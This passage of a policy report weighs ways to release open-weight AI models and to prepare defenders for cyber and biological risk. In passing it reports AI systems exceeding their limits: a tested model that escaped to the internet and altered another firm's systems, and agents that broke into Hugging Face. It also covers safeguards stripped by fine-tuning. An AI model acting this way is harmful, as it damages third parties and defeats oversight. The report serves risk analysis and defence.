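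*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore presents undetected growth in total risk as a possible result of shifting baselines, not a measured one. Researchers could look for it by collecting the risk assessments published with successive open-weight models, recording each developer's baseline, and testing all the models against a 2024 baseline. If each assessment reported little added risk while the baselines kept rising, and the tests showed a large total increase, the shifting baselines would have hidden that growth.

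## Choosing how to release open weights so that defenders keep some time

A developer has other options besides publishing a model's weights immediately or never releasing them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide by UK AISI's safeguards researchers, describes eleven measures. It identifies two as especially important: filtering the training data, and audits in which evaluators have full access to the model and can modify it as an attacker might. No measure guarantees safety, but a developer can combine most of them.

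| Option | Time it gives defenders | Cost to legitimate users | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | None directly | Days or weeks of waiting | Outsiders find an ability the tests missed |
| Give evaluators and defenders early access | The head start, for those admitted | Everyone else waits | Serious flaws are still unfixed on release day |
| Delay the weights | The delay, unless a comparable open-weight model appears first | No private use in the meantime | The weights leak, or a rival publishes first |
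| Remove dangerous material from training | Unmeasured, but probably more for biology than for hacking | Weaker help in neighbouring subjects | A little retraining restores the ability |
| Harden safeguards against fine-tuning | Minutes to days so far | Some lost performance | Altered copies appear online |
| Release a weaker version | Until an open-weight model matches the stronger one | Loss of the withheld ability | Outsiders train the weaker version up to the stronger one's level |
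| Keep the model closed | Until someone else publishes a comparable model | All the benefits of open weights | Thieves take the weights, or users bypass the safeguards |

### Testing and early access

Every other release choice depends on tests, though tests alone give defenders no time. A developer should test the most dangerous version an attacker could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and should start during training. Z.ai writes in its model card for GLM-5.3 that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended the model to score more than twice as high as its predecessor at exploiting them. Regular exploit tests during training would reveal such a jump while the developer can still change the training.

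Outside evaluators need enough time for their findings to affect the release decision. Moonshot gave AISI and CAISI early access to Kimi K3, and their joint assessment, published by NIST, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. But Moonshot had already promised in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. Promising a date makes it awkward for a developer to act on a bad result. It is better to announce the conditions for release and let the date depend on them.

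Early access helps defenders most when it goes to people who can change the affected code. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than open-source maintainers could fix them, so a developer who gives early access only to people who look for flaws will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights before. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as seeing this as a sign that Chinese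 risk management was "becoming more sophisticated".

The reason for the delay was new, but its length was not unusual. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights, and left a 12-day gap for K3.1 Pro in October. Z.ai kept to its schedule. On the evening of 25 August, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) still gave Friday the 28th as the release date, which is further evidence against the earlier date that some accounts give.

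Axios reports that Z.ai also offered open-source maintainers outside its partner group a scan of their code by a GLM model. By then, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. SiliconANGLE adds that the flaws were in 269 projects and that one was in code written 40 years ago.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August in response that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. His prediction is plausible, although he runs a competitor and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. The best public evidence for it so far is the attacker who used GLM-5.3 in some sessions against South Korean banks, but it is unclear whether two more weeks of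 delay would have helped those banks.

In two weeks, a company can install overdue updates, take exposed systems offline and scan its own code, but that is far too little time to fix what the scans find. Between late May and late August, maintainers fixed about 320 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or roughly 46 every two weeks. At that rate, fixing just the critical and high-severity flaws on Z.ai's list would take most of a year. Two weeks was also too short for CAISI to publish its assessment, which came out 34 days after the hosted launch.

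The delay held back less than it might seem to, because ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day through a coding subscription that started at $18 a month. Some press reports, including a Wired article reposted by traeai, described a limited release to trusted partners, who may have had fewer restrictions. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. If the hosted version's safeguards were as easy to bypass as those of the downloaded version later proved to be, the delay mainly let Z.ai keep logging use and closing accounts.

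Z.ai's model card reports no findings from the two weeks of assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release. A developer can easily avoid this by stating beforehand which result would extend the delay and publishing a summary of the findings afterwards.

A longer delay helps only until another developer publishes a comparable model. If the delay is $d$ days and the rival model would appear $r$ days after the original release date, defenders gain

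$$\min(d, r) \text{ days}.$$

For GLM-5.3, $r$ was at most 68 days, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on day 68. It may have been closer to a month, because the bank attacker was using DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash by early October. If GLM-5.3's weights had come out four weeks later, CAISI could have published its findings first, leaving eight days to act on them. Users who wanted to run the model privately would have had to wait, but the hosted service would have covered many other uses.

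### Removing dangerous material from training

Filtering removes dangerous documents from the training data. A developer has to commit to this before the main training run, often months before anyone knows how capable the model will be. Casper and colleagues, who set out 16 open problems in managing open-weight risks, point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and may then have to start again.

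The best early evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The other filter used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

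O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with public questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the filtered models could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance, but on unrelated subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

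That is still little work for a serious attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to do 100 steps could probably do thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, since the harmless dataset they used and its companion sets together cost more than $200,000 to build. It is unknown how many weeks or months this would add for an attacker.

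Another weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or that a search tool found. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find. The experiment also used small models and exam questions, so it provides little evidence on whether a much stronger model could infer what the filter had removed.

Later work on model size is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is about 400 times that size, and the experiments don't show whether the trend continues that far.

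In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and actively suppressed the unwanted subject throughout training, using medicine as a test case. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved with size. The choice of medicine also shows the problem with aiming too broadly, because a developer who suppressed it in a real product would take away something many people use.

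A more precise filter would reduce that drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also finds that a developer could train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, but that doing so would be quite expensive for an outsider. A developer could therefore publish the filtered weights and offer vetted biologists a restored version as a closed service.

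Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, and they cannot say why, partly because developers publish so little about what they remove. The evidence from specialised biological models is mixed. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but later retraining on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities they wanted to prevent. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that such models might still hold some of the excluded knowledge in a form that ordinary tests miss.

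### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot tried a similar approach for hacking in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not add marginal risk by extending what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

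| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. Since attackers could already use V4.1-Flash, the filter denied them only the gain from 85.7% to 90.5%, and defenders gained very little time. Legitimate users also lost little, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

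The small downside and the small benefit of filtering probably have the same cause. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, try something and learn from the error. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so a developer could remove every document about attacks and still leave most of the skill. Removing the rest would ruin the model's ability to program. By contrast, a model cannot easily infer facts about a dangerous virus from the rest of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a small share of documents.

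Hacking skill also comes from practice. GLM-5.3 improved by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, not by reading new text that Z.ai could have filtered. A developer can leave out the hacking exercises, but the model can still practice on general coding tasks, where a program can reward success automatically. Nobody can automatically reward a model for success in a virology laboratory.

Moonshot's result is not a fair test of the strictest possible filter, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, and K3 had presumably already learned about attacks. A model filtered from the start might have lost more of its ability to attack. Casper and colleagues still consider filtering for hacking an open question because attack and defence overlap so much. Other developers should also train a version without the cuts, as Moonshot did, because the comparison showed how little the cuts achieved.

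### Hardened safeguards

Some training methods are meant to make a model's refusals, or its ignorance of a subject, survive fine-tuning. UK AISI's researchers write that current versions fail within minutes, after training on a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it laborious.

These methods are more useful when combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues added one called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and circuit breaking made them much worse at it. But none of the defences they tested held against a combination of attacks. Customers who adapt a model for innocent purposes can also damage circuit breaking, though the filtering survived such changes.

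A developer can look for failure by searching for altered copies, but will find only those that people publish. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed and three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3, and has counted about 410,000 downloads in one month.

### Weaker versions and closed models

Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still withholding the full model. This kind of release gives users a model to run privately and keeps the strongest abilities on the developer's servers, but further training may make the weaker model stronger. GLM-5.2 looked months behind the frontier at building exploits until Z.ai trained it further. Before publishing a weaker version, a developer should therefore train a copy with its own best methods and test it. If the copy comes close to the withheld model, releasing the weaker version gives defenders only as much time as outsiders need to repeat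 that training.

Developers could also separate the versions by subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a training method that can produce one model with a dangerous ability, for trusted users, and one without it. For biology, most users might not notice any loss.

Keeping the model closed is the only option a developer can reverse later, so it is the sensible choice when tests are unfinished or their results are unclear. It gives defenders no more time than an indefinite delay would, and it can leave some of them worse off. Hugging Face, for example, would have been worse off during its July breach if it had not had open weights.

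How to release the weights should depend on what defenders could do with the extra time. People can patch software in weeks, so if a model's main danger is hacking, a delay of six weeks or more with early access for maintainers is justified. Developing a vaccine or stocking a hospital with protective equipment takes far longer, so a short delay achieves almost nothing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of such a model should keep the weights closed if it did not filter the training data, or if the filtering did not hold up when the model was retrained.

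## Planning for the case of no warning time

Careful release choices help only if every capable developer makes them. Most plans also assume that the danger will appear first in a closed model. Defenders have no warning time if an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability at about the same time as the first closed model, or if a developer publishes weights that contain the ability before anyone has tested for it. In either case, attackers can already download the model by the time defenders learn of the danger.

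### How the warning could disappear

An open-weight model would most likely gain an ability before any closed model through further training of weights that people already have. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 within two months, mainly by training it further. Defenders already knew about automated exploit building from Mythos Preview. If the extra training had instead produced an ability that no closed model had shown, the first sign would have been Z.ai's own test results. Less skilled groups can also retrain published weights, and they may not test or announce the resulting models.

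Developers can also release a model before they know everything it did in testing, or before they tell anyone about it. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how a testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta began selling access to the model on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August. If Meta had published the weights on 9 July, anyone could have had a copy for 27 days before the public learned of the incident.

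An open-weight developer is unlikely to take the lead in general ability soon, since the best open-weight model was still three months behind in December and the new chip rule will probably slow its successors. A lead in one skill is more plausible. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws. Several developers can also reach the same level of ability at almost the same time. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. If one of the four had published its model's weights, the warning time might have been only weeks.

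A closed developer could also publish its own best model. Meta planned in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta does not lead the frontier. The leading companies don't release the weights of even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Defenders would then at least know the release date in advance.

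Theft is the hardest route to estimate. No thief appears to have published the weights of a leading closed model, but a government that stole them would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

The five cyber lags measured in 2026 ranged from about two to five months, so a lag of zero would be shorter than any seen so far. The percentile rule for short lags gives a one-in-six chance that the next lag will be under two months, and a smaller chance that it will be zero. But defenders face more than one dangerous ability. If five abilities each had an independent 5% chance of arriving without warning, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

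### Plans that fail without a closed model in the lead

With no warning time, any plan that begins when a closed model fails a safety test would start too late or never start. China's government may have such a plan. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that several Chinese experts expect American developers to run into extraordinary dangers first, and suggests that officials may be counting on this for time to block a release. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the government and everyone else would lose that warning.

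Safeguards that depend on controlling access also fail. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A developer can do that with a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not with copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

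Early-access programmes also lose much of their value. Project Glasswing gave defenders a model that attackers couldn't get. If the most dangerous model is already public, closed developers may have nothing better to offer defenders.

### Building on forecasts

Defenders can start preparing before any test finds a danger. In *Tipping the Scales* (September 2025), Withers warned that future AI systems could carry out whole cyberattacks without human involvement, though he thought models at the time showed only early signs of this. He recommended stronger cybersecurity policy and more research on AI for defence. An organisation that acted on his warning would have had about eleven months to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights came out, compared with 143 days if it had waited for Mythos Preview.

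It is hard to persuade anyone to pay for defenses against a threat that has been forecast but not demonstrated, because the forecast may be wrong. The safest early investments help against many threats. Tested backups limit the damage from ransomware whether a person or a model broke in, and better ventilation in hospitals would reduce the spread of both natural and engineered diseases.

Withers also gives a financial reason to start early. A defender has to examine every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same effort on a few. If the best results require running a model for a long time, an attacker may be able to afford that for its few targets when a defender can't afford it for all its systems. GLM-5.3's low prices have eased this problem for now, but retiring unneeded systems is still cheaper than continuing to scan them.

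### Controls outside the model

Some controls work whether an attacker gets advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. A company that already screens orders can quickly add a new sequence to its list, but getting every supplier in the world to screen could take years of legislation and diplomacy. Screening misses sequences that nobody knows to be dangerous, and it doesn't cover materials that people can obtain without ordering DNA.

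Automatic software updates shorten the time in which attackers can exploit a flaw after its fix is published. A software maker has to build the update system beforehand, but each fix then reaches most users within days. Updates can't repair flaws that the maker hasn't found. They can also break things, and a hospital can't let an untested update stop its infusion pumps. Withers points out that attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less than defenders do when their tools fail.

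Cloud providers can check who rents large numbers of chips, close accounts used for attacks and share evidence with one another. A provider that hosts the model can also screen requests. One that only rents out hardware sees much less, and closer inspection would take away the privacy that leads many legitimate users to choose open weights. Providers could tighten identity checks within weeks, but the checks would not stop an attacker who owns eight suitable chips, uses a hacked server or rents from a company in a country that doesn't cooperate.

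### Better tools for defenders

Developers of closed models often have stronger models that they haven't released. If an open-weight model suddenly matches the best public one, these developers could give defenders an unreleased model within days, provided they had already vetted the defenders and agreed on terms with them. This plan fails if the open-weight model is better than any the developers have, or if the unreleased model is itself too risky to share.

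Saxe argues that access to the best models must extend well beyond the security staff of large companies to the firms that build security products, because today's products save defenders much less labour than the models could. This would help small organisations that will never join an early-access programme but do buy antivirus software or email filtering. But new products take months to build and sell, so access that begins after a surprise release would come too late to help these organisations.

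Open-weight models are the only kind of tool defenders are sure to have on the day of a surprise open release, because they can download the same model as the attackers. Uren reports that during its July breach, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The Next Web reports that Cisco has since released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

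Before a breach, an organisation that wants to use an open-weight model this way has to buy or reserve the hardware, install the software and train someone to use it. It can then replace the model whenever a newer one appears.

### Legal limits on open releases

Governments could instead try to prevent the release of dangerous weights. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the testing. The paper considers the SAFE AI Act stronger overall. That bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act,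 would set no binding federal safety standards, and none of the three is law.

The right time to act on open weights is at approval, before release, because nobody can withdraw them later. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the SAFE AI Act would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority is useful for open weights only if officials learn of the danger before publication.

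Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold over those 18 months.

Courts may limit any such law. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

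American rules have so far mostly not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the export rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes them too. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an expert who calls limits on the use of Chinese models a separate fight over access and procurement. The administration had considered making American companies liable for breaches caused by Chinese models they host.

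The main question for a defender is whether a limit would bind the foreign developers who publish most of the leading open-weight models.

| Limit | Would it bind Z.ai or Moonshot? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US approval before release | Only if they want American hosts and customers | They can publish from China |
| Liability or bans for US hosts | No, but it would bind companies that distribute their models | Attackers can use foreign hosts or their own hardware |
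| Chip limits | Indirectly, by reducing what they can train | No effect on weights already published |
| Chinese approval before release | Yes | Beijing may wait for an incident |
| US–China agreement | Yes, if Beijing enforces it | Slow to negotiate, and other countries could still publish |
| Pact among AI companies | Only if they join | The lag shrinks if only closed developers slow down |

MacCarthy disputes the common claim that a US ban on a published model would be pointless. People have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud service, and US law can reach the largest of these sites and services. He compares a ban with gun control, which improves safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works for casual misuse but is less convincing for a ransomware gang, which needs only one copy of the weights and can afford to run them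 privately.

He argues more convincingly that requiring every model to pass safety tests before companies could sell or host it in the United States would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate before release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a similar proposal and notes that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit models before offering them to the public. Those checks concern political content, but they show that a large market can impose such a condition.

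Chip limits can slow the next large model, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work if they target the right chokepoints. But these controls do little to stop people from further training a model they already have, which is the most likely route to a surprise.

Only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights. Webster has no doubt that it could, but it appears to tolerate a good deal of risk. On 17 August he asked whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of a model as capable as Mythos. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights eleven days later. Webster thinks a serious incident could change officials' minds, and notes that they might then require safer training instead of ending open releases.

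An agreement between the United States and China would be the most complete limit. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against online child abuse networks and scam centres, and he hoped that AI safety talks planned for September would be a start. Just Security suggests a neutral international testing agency whose results every government would accept. Both the agreement and the agency would need a common standard for "dangerous", and American companies and officials could not agree on one among themselves in June.

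A slowdown that leaves out open-weight developers could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, proposes an independently verified agreement among leading AI companies to pace their development until safety research catches up. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier. If closed developers stopped for three months and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the lag would almost disappear. Open-weight developers would probably slow down too, since they would have less to copy, and dangerous abilities would arrive later than without the pact, but they might arrive in open-weight models first.

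### Slow the spread, or assume it

People who favour restriction stress that a mistaken release is permanent. MacCarthy cites a demonstration in which a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct, so the demonstration shows that the model did not refuse, but not that it could help someone make the virus. Still, a government that waits for proof that a model has this ability may not get it until someone uses the model in an attack.

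Their opponents expect attackers to get the models anyway and think restriction mostly hurts defenders. Saxe complains that the government cut off Mythos 5, which Anthropic's staff monitor around the clock, just as GLM-5.2 gave attackers a private alternative. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends keeping both open and proprietary models available so that defensive tools can spread, and dropping export controls that miss their aims. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

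The last argument counts against a ban on American open models, but not against MacCarthy's proposal of safety tests for all models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also reject the choice between the two camps and argue for combining technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a society can repair the weakness in question. For software, several months of delay help only if someone pays for the repairs, and that funding helps even if the delay doesn't happen. A country that can't build its biological defences in time has more reason to accept the drawbacks of restriction.

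The two sides do conflict over closed models. Saxe would give defenders wide access to them even if attackers sometimes gained access too. The risk outweighs the benefit while closed models are far ahead, but once an open-weight model has caught up, refusing to help defenders with a closed model no longer keeps anything from attackers, who can use the open-weight one. Developers of closed models should therefore prepare looser rules for verified defenders and adopt them as soon as a comparable open-weight model appears.

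### A hospital network with six months, one month and no notice

An imaginary network of six hospitals has 400 servers, several thousand office computers and 300 old medical devices that no longer receive updates. Someone publishes an open-weight model that can carry out a whole intrusion without human help. The table shows what the hospitals could do with different amounts of notice.

| Task | Six months | One month | No notice |
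|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Clear the backlog and test updates on medical equipment | Update systems that face the internet | Rely on automatic updates already running |
| Old devices | Move all 300 to separate networks and order replacements | Disconnect those that can work offline | Disconnect what doctors can spare |
| Staff and supplier access | Require strong authentication everywhere | Require it for administrators and remote users | Shut off remote access that care doesn't depend on |
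| Backups | Restore every clinical system from an offline copy as a test | Make an offline copy and test patient records | Use whatever copy exists |
| Care without computers | Rehearse in all six hospitals | Rehearse in one emergency department | Follow existing paper procedures |

Backups are especially important. Uren's newsletter reported in July that a hacker had entered Romania's land registry with valid credentials, failed to extort the agency, and then wiped its database and backups. Official services had been offline for a week, and notaries could not record property sales. Automatic updates would not have stopped someone with a valid login, but a copy that the intruder could not reach from the agency's network would have let the agency recover.

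With no notice, almost everything in the last column depends on earlier work. The network therefore has to decide which tasks to do now and which to leave until a warning comes. Suppose a task costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $B$ if the network finishes it before the ability arrives. Let $q$ be the chance that the ability arrives at all during the planning period, and $p$ the chance that any warning is too short for the task. Acting now costs $C$. Waiting costs $C$ if a sufficient warning comes and $B$ if the ability arrives without one, so acting now is cheaper when

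$$C < q(1-p)C + qpB, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1 - q(1-p)}{qp}.$$

Suppose the ability has a 90% chance of arriving. Testing every backup takes about two months, and based on the 2026 lags, there is a one-in-six chance that the warning would be shorter than that. The network should do the tests now if they would prevent a loss of at least 1.7 times their cost. Shutting off unneeded remote access takes a week. If the chance of less than a week's warning is 5%, the loss prevented must be at least 3.2 times the cost, but the job is so cheap that it probably meets this threshold.

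Replacing the old devices takes more than a year, longer than any likely warning, so $p$ is practically 1 and the ratio falls to 1.1. Each task also protects against today's attackers, a further reason to start early that the calculation leaves out. Managers tend to begin with the quick jobs and put off the replacements until the danger is clearer. By then it will be too late to finish them, so the network should order the replacements first.
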